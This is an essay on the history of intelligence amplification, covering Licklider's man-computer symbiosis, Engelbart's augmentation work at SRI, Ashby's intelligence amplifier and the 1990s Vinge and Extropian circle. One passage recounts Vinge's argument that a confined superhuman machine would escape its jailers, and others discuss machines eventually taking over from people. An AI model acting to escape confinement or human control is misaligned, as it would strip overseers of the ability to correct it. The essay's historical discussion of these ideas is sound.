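# Licklider, Engelbart and the 1990s idea of intelligence amplification

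## The people, programs and terms involved

Intelligence amplification (IA) means using technology to raise effective human intelligence. The term covers both giving people better tools and changing their brains, either of which may let them solve harder problems. In the 1960s two Americans, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider and the engineer Douglas Engelbart, began research programs on the tools. They wanted computers to help people think, when few people had ever touched one. In the 1990s the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge named IA as one possible way to reach a "singularity", his word for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable to people of today. A loose circle of technological enthusiasts shared his interest.

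### Computers around 1960

Around 1960, programmers usually punched their instructions onto cards and handed the deck to an operator, who fed it to the machine. The machine ran everyone's jobs one after another, which was called batch processing, and programmers came back hours later for a printout. If a mistake on one card had stopped the program, they corrected the card and queued again. They couldn't look at partial results and adjust the program as it ran.

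Cost was the main reason. A large machine cost millions of dollars, and any time it sat idle while a person thought was wasted. According to the Computer History Museum's obituary of Engelbart, people were puzzled by anyone who wanted to use such machines for communication when telephones and printing already existed. Small computers were expensive too. The one Engelbart's laboratory used in 1963 had about 12 kilobytes of memory and cost well over $100,000, and after a crash someone had to reload the program from paper tape.

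A few people already worked directly with computers. Military operators sat at the consoles of SAGE, the American air-defence network, and Wesley Clark, at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, designed a series of machines with display screens for direct use. Licklider and Engelbart proposed extending direct use to ordinary intellectual work, such as planning, writing and reasoning through a problem. Hardly anyone thought this was worth the expense.

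Licklider's answer to the expense of computers was time-sharing, in which one computer switches among many users so quickly that each seems to have it to themselves. An early experimental system he helped build served two people at first and later five, all on teletypewriters. Kita (2003), in *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO*, points out that early time-sharing systems could not support heavy use of a display screen, and that Clark opposed time-sharing at MIT because of its limitations. Engelbart soon ran into the display problem himself.

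### Licklider, Engelbart and ARPA's money

Licklider (1915–1990) came to computers from the study of hearing. He held a doctorate in psychology, worked in Harvard's Psycho-Acoustic Laboratory during the Second World War and moved to MIT in 1950, where he soon joined an air-defence study as its "token psychologist". Through this work he came into contact with Lincoln Laboratory, and Clark later showed him what its interactive machines could do. In 1957 he joined Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), an acoustics consultancy in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and persuaded the firm to buy a digital computer. His 1960 essay "Man-Computer Symbiosis" described a close working partnership between people and computers, each with different strengths.

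Two years later Licklider became the first director of the Information Processing Techniques Office, the computing office of the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). The office's official purpose was to improve military command and control, as the Kennedy administration wanted, but he also had his own agenda. The government study that led to the office contained no mention of time-sharing, Kita notes, yet eight of the first nine organisations the office funded in 1963 had some connection with it.

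Engelbart (1925–2013) trained as a radar technician in the wartime Navy. While waiting in the Philippines to go home, he read a magazine article by the scientist Vannevar Bush about the "memex", an imaginary desk for storing and linking documents on microfilm. By 1950 he had an engineering degree, a steady job at an aeronautical laboratory in California and a fiancée. According to *Douglas Carl Engelbart* (Barnes, 1997), he realised at 25 that he had no goals left. He looked for a new one that would do the most for mankind.

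In *The Augmented Knowledge Workshop*, a memoir for a 1986 conference on the history of workstations, Engelbart described the reasoning that followed. He treated a problem's difficulty as its complexity multiplied by its urgency. Both were rising, and he thought their product was growing faster than people's ability to cope. He concluded that improving that ability would be a good use of a career, and considered what he could contribute as an electrical engineer. He pictured himself at a large screen, working with text and diagrams, with other people at other screens on the same computer. He had never used a computer, but he knew from radar that signals from a machine could drive a display.

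Engelbart could not make interactive computing into an acceptable thesis at Berkeley, so he took his doctorate there in 1955 on a different subject. In October 1957 he joined the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract research organisation in Menlo Park. A small Air Force grant in 1959, which SRI began to top up the next year, paid for him to work out his ideas. In October 1962 he delivered *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report on using tools, language, methods and training to improve people's ability to understand and solve complex problems.

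Engelbart found it harder to get money to build anything. One agency turned him down in 1961 because it thought Palo Alto was too far from the centres of computer expertise for him to find programmers. Licklider arrived at ARPA late in 1962, and Engelbart remembered "figuratively standing at the door" with his report and a proposal. Licklider could hardly refuse, since he had publicly declared man-computer symbiosis and time-sharing to be the new directions. The project had ARPA funding by early 1963.

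Engelbart had asked for a local computer and an interactive workstation, but Licklider's funding required him to connect a display to a machine in Santa Monica, hundreds of miles away, which another ARPA contractor was still converting to time-sharing. The first year produced little. Licklider then offered further support, but too little to pay for both a small staff and a computer. By Engelbart's account, the program was saved by an unexpected offer from Robert Taylor, a psychologist at NASA headquarters with whom he had left his papers months before. ARPA and NASA together paid for the first version of the system that became NLS (for "oN-Line System"), which Engelbart's group demonstrated at a San Francisco conference in 1968. Taylor later ran the ARPA office and continued to support the laboratory. ARPA's support lasted, in changing forms, until 1977.

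Most of this detail comes from Engelbart's memoir, written from memory more than twenty years later, and Kita's account of the Santa Monica episode quotes the same memoir. The order of events still looks secure. Licklider's office started the project, and NASA's money later rescued it. *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory* (Bardini and Friedewald, 2002) also places the growth of the laboratory's military funding after 1963. The Computer History Museum's obituary mentions only Taylor's funding, "first at NASA and then at ARPA", which a reader could easily take to mean that NASA came first.

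### Augmentation and artificial intelligence

Artificial intelligence took its name from a summer workshop that John McCarthy and others organised at Dartmouth College in 1956. Its researchers wanted machines that would think by themselves. They asked how a program might prove a hard theorem, while Engelbart asked how a mathematician with a screen, a good notation and some training might prove theorems that had been beyond her. Barnes describes this as the difference between automation and augmentation.

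Engelbart had at first hoped to find allies in the new field. Instead, specialists of every kind restated his proposals in the terms of their own disciplines, and he found the results "remarkably pallid" compared with what he had in mind. An information-retrieval researcher grew angry with him for denying that the whole scheme was information retrieval. Judging by Engelbart's account, he and the AI researchers never had a real argument about whether machines or people should do the thinking.

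People in the two camps sometimes shared machines, colleagues and sponsors, though they differed about whose intelligence they were trying to raise. Licklider developed BBN's time-sharing system with McCarthy, and he listed artificial intelligence among the five subjects his BBN group should investigate for its study of future libraries. Bardini and Friedewald count AI among the influences on Engelbart.

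### The circle around Vinge

Vinge taught at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. The editors of the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry quote him using the word in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, when he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. The best-known statement came ten years later, at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored in March 1993. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, named four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arrive:

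- computers might "wake up";
- large networks might do so together with their users;
- the link between a person and a computer might become so close that the person counts as superhuman;
- biologists might improve the natural human intellect.

He would be surprised, he added, if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge used "Intelligence Amplification" for the approach through networks and interfaces, to contrast it with AI. The phrase was older, and Engelbart had used it in 1962. Vinge applied it broadly, from giving people better tools to changing the mind itself. His modest example was a Ph.D. with a good workstation, who could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. He also discussed electrodes in the optic nerve and experiments on animal embryos whose brains would develop with computer hardware attached.

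The Extropians were a transhumanist movement that wanted to use technology to take people beyond their present limits. Max More, a philosopher born Max O'Connor, and a friend who wrote as T. O. Morrow produced fifty copies of the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988. An e-mail list followed in 1991 and a conference in 1994, according to *The Extropian Creed*. The movement's lexicon, which More (2001) compiled largely in the early 1990s, defines an Extropian as someone who seeks to overcome human limits, live indefinitely and become more intelligent. The movement's tone was cheerful and libertarian. The Observer (1995), which listed a man called Mark Plus among the notable members, reported that the Extropians had T-shirts, a special handshake and a habit of taking upbeat new names.

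The engineer K. Eric Drexler had popularised molecular nanotechnology, the proposal to build things with machines the size of molecules. In 1986 he and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in California to prepare the public for it. Drexler also thought that people could confine superhuman machines and safely use their results. Vinge disagreed. He compared such a machine to a person locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly, and argued that the prisoner would find a way out, given years of his own time.

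Eliezer Yudkowsky was thirteen when Vinge gave his 1993 paper. Late in 1998 he told the Extropians that he was "a fanatic Singularitarian". He wanted something smarter, more powerful and more ethical than himself to exist, and said he did not care how it came about or what happened to the human race afterwards. The following April he announced a separate mailing list. In *LIST*, Yudkowsky (1999) described complaints that Extropian discussion produced too little practical work and involved nobody with the resources to do any. The new list was for people who meant to bring about the singularity as fast as possible, and its rules barred debate on ethics and on whether a future was desirable in principle.

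Mark Plus coined the word "singularitarian" for someone who advocates the idea that technological progress will cause a singularity. According to a recollection by Yudkowsky reproduced on the Alignment Forum, Plus did little with the word and let Yudkowsky have it when he asked. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) narrowed it to people who think the creation of greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and who work towards it. Writers have since used it for anyone who predicts a singularity, according to LessWrong's *Singularitarianism* entry. The word fits the whole 1990s circle, including Vinge, only in some such loose sense.

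In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2008 he and the economist Robin Hanson argued at length on a blog about how suddenly a self-improving AI would pull ahead of everyone else. They later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

### Two questions, and a timeline

Over this history, the meaning of "augmentation" grew to include re-engineering the thinker. When SRI sold Engelbart's system in 1977, the new owners named the software AUGMENT. In More's lexicon, an "augment" is a person whose physical or mental abilities technology has expanded beyond the natural human range. Engelbart had treated language, method and training as equal in importance to machines, but Yudkowsky insisted that greater-than-human intelligence had to involve better hardware and that a new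 personal philosophy was not enough.

The other question is about control. Many people have hoped that humans will stay in charge if they amplify themselves instead of building separate minds. The older work can seem to support that hope, because Engelbart designed his program to have a person at the console. How much did it support the hope once amplification included changes to the person?

| Year | Event |
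|---|---|
| 1956 | McCarthy and colleagues hold the Dartmouth workshop on artificial intelligence. The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby publishes "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier". |
| 1957 | Licklider joins BBN; Engelbart joins SRI. |
| 1960 | Licklider publishes "Man-Computer Symbiosis". |
| 1962 | Licklider takes over ARPA's computing office. Engelbart completes *Augmenting Human Intellect*. |
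| 1963 | ARPA begins to fund Engelbart. |
| 1965 | The British mathematician I. J. Good predicts an "intelligence explosion" among machines that design better machines. |
| 1968 | Engelbart's group demonstrates NLS on 9 December. |
| 1977 | SRI sells NLS to the computer-services company Tymshare. |
| 1983 | Vinge writes of a coming "singularity" in *Omni*. |
| 1986 | Drexler and Peterson found the Foresight Institute. |
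| 1988 | More and Morrow start *Extropy*. Engelbart and his daughter Christina found the Bootstrap Institute to continue his work. |
| 1993 | Vinge sets out IA as an alternative to AI on the way to the singularity. |
| 1999 | Yudkowsky starts the Singularitarian mailing list. |
| 2000 | Yudkowsky publishes *The Singularitarian Principles* and co-founds the Singularity Institute. |
| 2008 | Hanson and Yudkowsky debate self-improving AI. |

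## Licklider's symbiosis, a partnership expected to end

Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, took his central term from biology, where symbiosis means a close union between two dissimilar organisms. His example was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree cannot reproduce without the insect, and the insect cannot eat without the tree because its larva lives and feeds in the ovary of the fig. Licklider hoped that people and computers would one day work on problems in a similarly close union, and he wrote that no such partnership yet existed.

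The comparison is loose, since neither a computer nor its user would die without the other. Licklider kept two features of biological symbiosis: the partners differ in kind, and together they can do something that neither can do alone.

Licklider distinguished symbiosis from two arrangements that engineers already knew. In 1954 J. D. North, of the aircraft firm Boulton Paul, had written about the "mechanically extended man". The human operator, who might be a crane driver, initiates and directs the work and judges the result, while the machine extends his arm or eye. Licklider objected that this system contains only one organism, the human, and that everything else is there to help him.

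Automation had meanwhile produced nearly the reverse in some large computer-centred control systems, where designers automated what they could and gave people the remaining jobs. An operator might, for example, pick aircraft out of radar clutter because no program could do it reliably. Licklider suggested that North might call these systems "humanly extended machines". Licklider called them "semi-automatic", meaning that their designers had aimed at full automation and fallen short.

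Licklider knew this kind of system well. SAGE, short for Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, grew out of the air-defence study he had joined at MIT. Kita's encyclopedia entry *Licklider, Joseph Carl Robnett* defines "man-computer symbiosis" as his name for semi-automatic systems that include human factors. That definition misses the distinction he was drawing, because SAGE included people but was not symbiotic in his sense.

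Licklider's first aim was to have computers help people formulate problems. Computers of the time solved problems that somebody had already formulated completely, and a program halted if it met a case its author had not foreseen. He wanted people to be able to use the computer to test a guess and find its flaws while they were still deciding what the question was.

Licklider's other aim was speed. To show that the usual procedure was too slow, he asked readers to imagine directing a battle with it. The commander formulates his problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the computer takes 5 minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to run it. The commander gets a sheet of paper 20 feet long, full of numbers, which only suggests a tactic to explore by simulation. Licklider thought a company president would take up symbiosis only as a hobby, because business usually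 left time for briefings.

### The 1957 time study

All this assumed that much of thinking consisted of things computers did well. Licklider looked for a time-and-motion study of scientific or technical work, like those factory engineers used to record how workers spent each minute, but found none. So in the spring and summer of 1957 he tracked his own activities during the hours he regarded as work.

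Licklider soon found that he was mostly keeping records, so he kept them in less detail than he had planned. The results still gave him pause. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He spent much longer finding information than digesting it. He spent hours plotting graphs and more hours telling an assistant how to plot them, but when the graphs were finished he saw the relations at once.

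Licklider told a similar story three decades later in *J. C. R. Licklider Interview* (Aspray and Norberg, 1988), recorded for the Charles Babbage Institute. His student Jerry Elkind had run experiments on manual tracking, and the results filled a hundred or so sheets of graph paper, too many to see all together. The two men marked every data point with a heavy blob, laid the sheets on the floor below a mezzanine and looked down from above, where the pattern was obvious.

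Licklider recorded only his own work, so his record can't show how common this kind of working life was. He admitted that the sample was inadequate, and he hoped he was not typical but feared that he was. He published no breakdown of the hours, so readers cannot tell how he classed an hour spent plotting a graph and wondering what it meant. He probably had such hours, because he told Aspray and Norberg that he often knew how a result would come out before he had quite finished preparing it, so some of his insight apparently came during the clerical work.

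Licklider also had an interest in finding that clerical work took up much of his time. In the same year, Kita reports, he sent the Air Force a proposal for a "Truly SAGE System", a network of information centres where many people would share a large computer. Kita repeats the 85 per cent figure when describing the 1960 paper but does not mention that Licklider got it by observing only himself.

Even if the figure is right, it limits what faster clerical work could achieve. If a machine removed half of the preparation, the whole job would go about 1.7 times as fast. If it did all of the preparation instantly and the other 15 per cent of the work went no faster, the job would take 15 per cent as long as before, a gain of a little under seven times. To do better than that, a computer would have to speed up the thinking as well.

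Licklider also observed that his choices of what to attempt depended, to an "embarrassingly great extent", on whether he could face the clerical work. This may matter more than the percentage. A diary can't measure it, because a problem nobody attempts takes up no hours. If he was right, much of the benefit would come from questions people had previously not bothered to ask.

### Who does what

Licklider based his case for a partnership on the differences between people and computers. He called people "noisy, narrow-band devices", but their nervous systems have a great many channels working in parallel, and they can change their plans when they learn something new. Computers were fast and accurate, but they could perform only one or a few elementary operations at a time and followed their programs. Licklider granted that a rigorous comparison would need many qualifiers. He inferred that each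 side could compensate for the other's weaknesses. This is plausible but does not follow automatically, and later researchers have tested it by experiment.

Licklider gave people the leading role. They would set the goals, supply the motivation, ask questions, form hypotheses, and think up mechanisms and models. They would remember, for example, that someone had done possibly relevant work around 1947, and have an idea which journal it might be in. They would also decide what counted as a good answer, judge the computer's output, and guide the general line of thought.

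Licklider also gave people the job of handling unlikely events. Each event may be very improbable, but he pointed out that the sum of their probabilities is often much too large to neglect. If each of a hundred independent faults has a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring on a given day, the operator has nearly a one-in-ten chance of facing at least one that day.

The computer would turn a hypothesis into a model and test the model against data. It would run simulations, answer questions, and transform and plot figures, in several ways if the user wasn't sure what he wanted to see. Where there was enough basis for formal analysis, it could use statistics or game theory to make a simple evaluation of a proposed course of action. It would also help where it could with diagnosis, matching patterns and recognising what was relevant, though Licklider expected it to take "a clearly secondary status"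 there. In 1988 he said the split was mainly between heuristic work, which relies on judgement and rules of thumb, and algorithmic work, which follows a fixed procedure.

One of Licklider's tasks from 1957 shows how the partnership might work. He needed to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech at different speech-to-noise ratios, but no two experimenters had defined or measured that ratio in the same way. He spent several hours on calculations to make the results comparable, and then needed only a few seconds to learn what he wanted to know.

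Suppose one laboratory measured speech by its peak level and another by its average level, and the peaks were 12 decibels higher. A point at 12 on the first laboratory's scale would then be at 0 on the second's. A computer could make that correction for every point in all six experiments and draw the curves on one set of axes. Licklider would still have to decide whether the comparison was worth making and which definition suited his purpose.

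Then he would look at the curves and, if one sat well away from the others, he might suspect that experimenter's choice of listeners and ask for the plot again without it, or with a different conversion. He might never ask if each new plot took an afternoon, but if it took a few seconds, he could follow up a dozen such suspicions in a morning. Following up suspicions this way is much closer to what Licklider meant by formulative thinking than saving hours on arithmetic is.

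Licklider thought that in many operations the contributions of the user and the computer would blend so completely that an analyst could hardly separate them. For instance, each might find a relevant precedent, and the computer might then propose the action that the user already favoured.

He also noticed that people give each other goals but gave computers exact steps to follow. Travellers from Boston to Los Angeles, for example, don't usually set out with a detailed specification of the route. Licklider saw two ways to let a user give a computer a goal. Programmers could write programs that worked out their own procedures, or they could supply ready-made routines that the user could call by name and string together like words. He thought the ready-made routines were the simpler project and that researchers had neglected them. Programs that found their own procedures had so far achieved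 nothing of substance, but he considered their implications far-reaching. Such a program makes choices its user would otherwise have made, so the machine's share of the work could grow without anyone deciding that it should.

Almost none of the equipment for this partnership existed when Licklider wrote. He wanted time-shared computers, much larger memories, better programming languages and a desk surface on which both the person and the computer could draw. Nothing he knew of was nearly as convenient as a pencil and a doodle pad. He guessed that it might take five years to build a machine that could recognise about 2,000 spoken words. He thought that in 10 or 15 years there might be "thinking centers" that combined the work of a library with the symbiotic functions and served users over leased lines.

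### How long it would last

The first task on Licklider's list for people was to set the goals and supply the motivations, "at least in the early years". He didn't explain who or what would do this afterwards. In the summary at the head of the paper, he left out the phrase and wrote simply that people would set the goals. Quoted alone, the summary makes the arrangement look permanent, which the body of the paper does not promise. This matters for the later argument that amplified people would stay in charge.

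Licklider wrote that symbiosis was "probably not the ultimate paradigm" for complex systems. He thought it entirely possible that machines would in time outdo the human brain in most of the functions people considered their own. As evidence he cited Herbert Gelernter's recent program for an IBM computer, which proved theorems in plane geometry at about the pace of Brooklyn high-school students and made similar mistakes. He also cited the "general problem solver" of Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw, which might remove some of the restrictions that kept such programs to narrow subjects.

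Licklider conceded the distant future of thinking to "machines alone". The concession was partly tactical, since he said he was making it to avoid an argument with "(other) enthusiasts for artificial intelligence". But the word "other" implies that he counted himself among the enthusiasts, and the forecast fits what he had written a few lines earlier. He expected machines to take over only after "a fairly long interim" in which people and computers together made the main intellectual advances.

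He based the length of the interim on an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would not do much thinking "of military significance" before 1980. That left about five years from 1960 to develop symbiosis and 15 years to use it. His thinking centres fit awkwardly into this schedule, because centres that opened in 1970 or 1975 would have had only ten or five years of use before 1980.

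Licklider was very probably citing his own committee, so the study group was not much of an independent check. Kita describes a report that Licklider presented in November 1958 for a committee on the roles of people in future Air Force systems. The report's title began with "Man-Computer Symbiosis", and it described what machines alone could not yet do in the same words he used in 1960.

Licklider did not put much weight on the date, adding that the 15 years "may be 10 or 500". With a range that wide, he committed himself only to the order of events, in which a period of partnership comes before machines that think on their own.

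Licklider described the same order in a 1988 interview with Aspray and Norberg. He said the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy had tended to see interactive computing as a convenience for writing AI programs, whereas he had expected an "interval" before "machines taking over". He hadn't known how long it would last, but it had looked considerable. He was recalling a disagreement from decades earlier, but his account agrees closely with what he had published at the time.

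### A goal or a stage

Licklider looked forward to the interim, writing that those years should be "intellectually the most creative and exciting in the history of mankind". His hope seems compatible with his forecast that the partnership would end. If building it took five years and people then had even ten years to use it, the work could still be well worth doing, and an uncertain deadline was a reason to start soon. Some readers have found the hope and the forecast hard to reconcile. Campbell, in *J. C. R. Icarus*, a blog post on the paper, picks out the interim passage as showing both a planner and a dreamer, who "don't quite go together".

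Kita connects Licklider's idea of symbiosis to his doubts about automation. As a psychologist who had studied the brain and human speech, Licklider was sceptical that engineers would soon automate decision-making and problem-solving, so military systems would still need people and somebody had to design for them. This explanation fits the 1958 report and the 1960 paper well. Kita also says Licklider suggested that a computer partner would be preferable to complete automation, but the paper offers little support for that. Licklider argued that the partnership would think much better than a person alone, but he never argued that it would think better than the machines that might eventually replace it, or that people should continue it once such machines existed.

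Licklider's work at ARPA was consistent with his expectation that the partnership would end. He funded interactive computing and insisted that Project MAC, the large MIT program he sponsored, include artificial intelligence. According to Kita, only time-sharing received more of the office's money than AI between 1962 and 1975. Licklider expected AI techniques to make interactive computing more flexible while the partnership lasted. He supported both the partnership and the research most likely to end it, and there is no sign that this troubled him.

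Licklider wrote less about the end of the partnership after 1960. *Libraries of the Future*, the 1965 book that came out of his BBN project, proposed a "procognitive system", a computer network through which readers at consoles could consult and work with stored knowledge. His group's equipment fell far short of this, with room for about three short technical articles. Licklider expected the cost-effectiveness of hardware to double every two years, so a researcher aiming at practical use in eight years should experiment on a machine 16 times as powerful as the eventual user could currently afford. He was planning for tools that would improve quickly but would still be used by a human reader.

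Licklider and Robert Taylor, who had backed Engelbart at NASA, wrote "The Computer as a Communication Device" in 1968. Digital Systems Research Center's *In Memoriam* (1990) reprints it with Licklider's 1960 paper. They had attended a project meeting that Engelbart ran through a computer, with shared screens and a mouse within everyone's reach. They thought the group had done a week's work in two days. They predicted that people would soon communicate better through a machine than face to face, and that the programs on the network would be "supplementary to one's own capabilities, rather than competitive".

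Licklider and Taylor also described an assistant called OLIVER, a set of programs that would look after minor matters for its owner. It would learn from experience whom its owner admired and what he would do for whom. The owner would remain in command but would no longer have to spell out every goal. The two men warned that the network might widen the gap in intellectual opportunity if only a favoured few enjoyed "intelligence amplification". They used the term to mean a person working with a console and good programs, with no change to the brain.

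On balance, Licklider saw symbiosis as a temporary stage, though one worth a career. The essay doesn't mention machines thinking alone, but this probably doesn't mean he had changed his mind and now expected the partnership to last. It describes networks that he and his co-author hoped to see within about six years, so they had little reason to discuss what might come after symbiosis. The 1988 interview is also evidence against a change of mind.

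Taylor's preface to the Digital Systems Research Center volume is dated six weeks after Licklider's death in June 1990. He praised the 1960 paper as a guide for decades of computer research and credited Licklider with a vision of "a better way of computing". He did not mention the interim, which Licklider describes on the third page of the reprint.

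## Engelbart's augmentation of the person together with tools, language, methods and training

Licklider asked how to divide work between a person and a computer. Engelbart began with the person, and asked how people already solved problems far too big to take in at once. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, Engelbart (1963) credited Licklider's paper with the clearest general case for the modern computer as a working partner, but the computer was only one part of what he wanted to improve.

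Engelbart gave his fullest account in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), the report he had finished the year before. He counted it as augmentation when people solved complex problems faster or better, or solved ones that had looked hopeless. He had in mind the problems of professionals such as diplomats, lawyers and scientists, whether the problems lasted twenty minutes or twenty years. He wanted a whole way of working rather than "isolated clever tricks", with room for hunches and trial and error as well as for powerful concepts and electronic aids.

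Engelbart opened with an imaginary architect at a screen three feet across, designing a building for a steep hillside with the help of a computer he called a "clerk". The clerk redraws the site from any angle and calculates that one window will reflect sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect keeps lists of specifications and considerations, which grow into a linked record of the thinking behind the design. A client or another architect can later load this record from tape, follow the reasoning and add notes.

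### The four means

Someone who has grown up in a society without cars or telephones has the same senses, muscles and brain as a Californian office worker, but he can't drive through traffic or call a committee meeting. Engelbart put the difference down to what the office worker's culture had given him, and sorted it into four "augmentation means":

- artifacts, the physical objects people use for comfort, for handling materials and for handling symbols;
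- language, which covers both the concepts into which a person divides the world and the symbols he attaches to them and thinks with;
- methodology, the procedures and strategies with which he organises his work on a problem;
- training, which brings his skill with the other three up to the point where they are of use.

Engelbart called the combination the H-LAM/T system, for a Human using Language, Artifacts and Methodology in which he is Trained. A clerk with a pencil and a filing system is already part of one. He proposed adding a computer and then redesigning everything else around it, because a change to any one of these means matters only through its effect on the person's work. A new machine might do little for someone who kept his old methods and had no training.

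### A hierarchy of small steps

People learn and act in small steps. According to Engelbart, they can solve problems that call for a very large step because their tools, language and methods break the problem into steps they can take. Each step consists of smaller ones. Writing a letter of the alphabet takes several pencil strokes, and each stroke takes several muscle movements. Writing is itself one step in producing a memo, and the memo may be one step in changing a policy.

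Each person builds up a stock of these processes, which Engelbart called a repertoire hierarchy and compared to a mechanic's tool kit. Some run entirely inside the person, and he called these "explicit-human". Machines carry out others unaided. Most of the interesting ones are composite, involving both the person and tools. A manager can plan and compose a one-paragraph memo in her head, and needs tools only to type and distribute it. For a long memo, she makes lists and writes several drafts, so she uses paper in the planning too.

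Someone also has to decide what to do next and check that it has been done. Later in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart pictured this supervision as a pyramid of contractors. Each plans a job, subcontracts it and oversees the result, until someone at the bottom does the actual work. In intellectual work, one person fills all these roles, including the labourer's, usually without training for most of them. If an analyst spends six hours of a ten-hour day keeping track of a problem and four on its substance, a tool that halved the tracking time would leave seven hours for the substance. Engelbart expected significant gains even from a computer that helped only with supervision.

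### The writing machine

To show how one improvement could affect the whole hierarchy, Engelbart imagined a fast electric typewriter that prints ordinary letters with a code hidden in each, using invisible components in the ink and special shaping of the character. A stylus on a flexible wire reads the code. When the writer runs the stylus along a line of an old draft, the machine types the line again on the new sheet, much like copy and paste on paper. The machine also stores what the stylus reads, so the writer can sweep quickly over a passage and think while the typing catches up.

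At first the writer only saves himself some retyping. But because he can now reorder a draft with little effort, he can put down his thoughts in any order, and seeing them on the page prompts new ones. When the draft gets too tangled, he compiles a cleaner version. He can therefore follow a more complicated train of thought without losing track of it. He can also update notes more easily, so he may find it worth keeping special files that he draws on and adds to as he works. With these files, he can use procedures that would once have been too much trouble.

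Changes can also spread down the hierarchy, when a new high-level ability gives a use to some low-level skill that had none before. Suppose the writer now keeps a file of passages to reuse. He could always have written paragraphs that made sense on their own, each with a label in the margin, but he had little reason to. The file gives him a reason, so he starts writing paragraphs this way, which makes the file more useful.

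Engelbart thought that such equipment would normally reach the market slowly and people would adjust to it gradually, but that researchers could go much faster by deliberately redesigning the whole hierarchy. The example doesn't show how large the benefit would be. A writer who can reorder a draft in minutes may think harder about it or may just make trivial changes. Engelbart accepted that no existing theory could evaluate the system as a whole and that researchers would have to experiment.

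Engelbart had no such results in 1962. He wrote a good part of the report as fiction, in which an expert called Joe demonstrates an advanced system to a visitor. Joe says that three people working together on it are perhaps ten times as effective as three similar people without it, but this figure is part of the story, not a measurement. Engelbart called the picture fanciful but believed it was also conservative.

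### Symbols, and a pencil tied to a brick

Engelbart saw the computer as the latest stage in a long history of thinking with symbols. People can do some thinking without words. A man who lets a door swing shut may picture someone behind him carrying hot coffee and put out an arm to stop the door. Words and numbers let people handle more than they can picture. A shepherd with 27 sheep can remember the number and count them instead of remembering what each sheep looks like. Later, people learned to write symbols down, with a stick in the sand or a pencil on paper. Engelbart expected computers to begin a further stage, in which a machine would rearrange and transform the symbols before the user's eyes.

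Engelbart linked this history to the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf's argument that the structure of a culture's language limits its view of the world. Engelbart's related "neo-Whorfian" hypothesis was that the means by which people control symbols outside their heads directly affect both a culture's language and its capability for effective intellectual work as they evolve. If Whorf was also right, a new writing tool would influence thought both directly and through language.

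Engelbart fastened a pencil to a brick because making existing tools worse was easier than building better ones. He compared writing with it to typing and to writing with an ordinary pencil. The brick made writing slower and less precise. Anyone who hurried had to write larger, and writing a passage twice tired an untrained hand and arm.

He then imagined a civilisation whose most convenient pencil had always been that heavy. Its governments and merchants would have kept records in a very different form. Fewer people would have bothered with calculations or long written arguments, or tried out sophisticated new concepts. They would probably have used symbols that took less movement to write.

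The experiment showed that a clumsy tool makes writing slow and tiring, which nobody doubted. A short session with a brick can't test the hypothesis, which is about what happens to a language and a way of thinking over many generations. The participants had learned to think with light pencils and still had the concepts they had gained that way. A society that grew up with heavy pencils would have had centuries to adapt, perhaps with briefer symbols or better-trained memories, and might have made up much of the loss. A serious test would need societies that differed in little besides their writing tools. Engelbart himself claimed only some intuitive support for the hypothesis, and assumed it "for the sake of discussion" to see what would follow.

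Engelbart's case for a better language is not strong either. He observed that English had changed much less than daily life since Shakespeare's time, and concluded that a language better suited to thinking was probably possible. But English may have changed so little because it was flexible enough not to need more change.

The Doug Engelbart Institute's *A Field Guide to 'Augmenting Human Intellect'* describes the 1963 chapter as distilling the findings for the public. The chapter omits the report's brick example but keeps a thought experiment about a cheap pocket device that takes cartridges, each able to hold an unabridged dictionary. A practised user could find any definition in under three seconds. Engelbart asked how vocabulary, schools and organisations would change if almost everyone carried one, and left the question open.

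### Ashby's intelligence amplifier

The term "intelligence amplifier" came from W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He described such a machine in a 1956 paper. TIME's news report *Intelligence Amplifier* compared the machine to a bulldozer, whose engine amplifies the driver's muscle power.

That year Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, also explained in what sense anything gets amplified. A crane driver uses the control handle to direct power that comes from coal or some other supply, and the driver's own effort does none of the lifting. The crane's designer, who has to account for all the energy, sees no real amplification, but the man who needs a ship loaded does. Ashby thought that both were right, and called the process "supplementation".

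The same thing can happen with control. Suppose a water bath needs 100 temperature corrections a day for a year, and each is a choice between raising and lowering, or one bit. That comes to 36,500 bits. If the owner can make a thermostat using 1,000 bits of design, he gets back about 36 times as much selection as he put in. The surroundings supply the rest, because the thermostat responds to the temperature directly, without the owner having to pass the information on. In another of Ashby's examples, twenty men cannot keep 2,000 rooms at a steady temperature and humidity by hand, but they may manage it by maintaining air conditioners.

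Ashby then suggested that problem-solving is largely, perhaps entirely, a matter of selection. Solving a puzzle means selecting one number from all possible numbers, or one line from all the lines someone could draw through a pattern of dots. Intelligence tests mostly measure a child's ability to pick suitable answers. If intellectual power is the power to select appropriately, then a machine that can amplify selection can amplify intellectual power. Ashby found a precedent in biology, where genes could not specify an adult brain in detail but produce a brain that gets the rest from its environment.

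Krippendorff explains in *Intelligence Amplification*, an entry in an online dictionary of cybernetics, that one part of such a machine generates possible courses of action and another selects those that meet a criterion set from outside. The designer need not know all the possibilities. If a programmer lists every good move for a chess computer, it will play no better than he does, but it may come to play better if it can work out more alternatives than he can and remember which ones succeeded.

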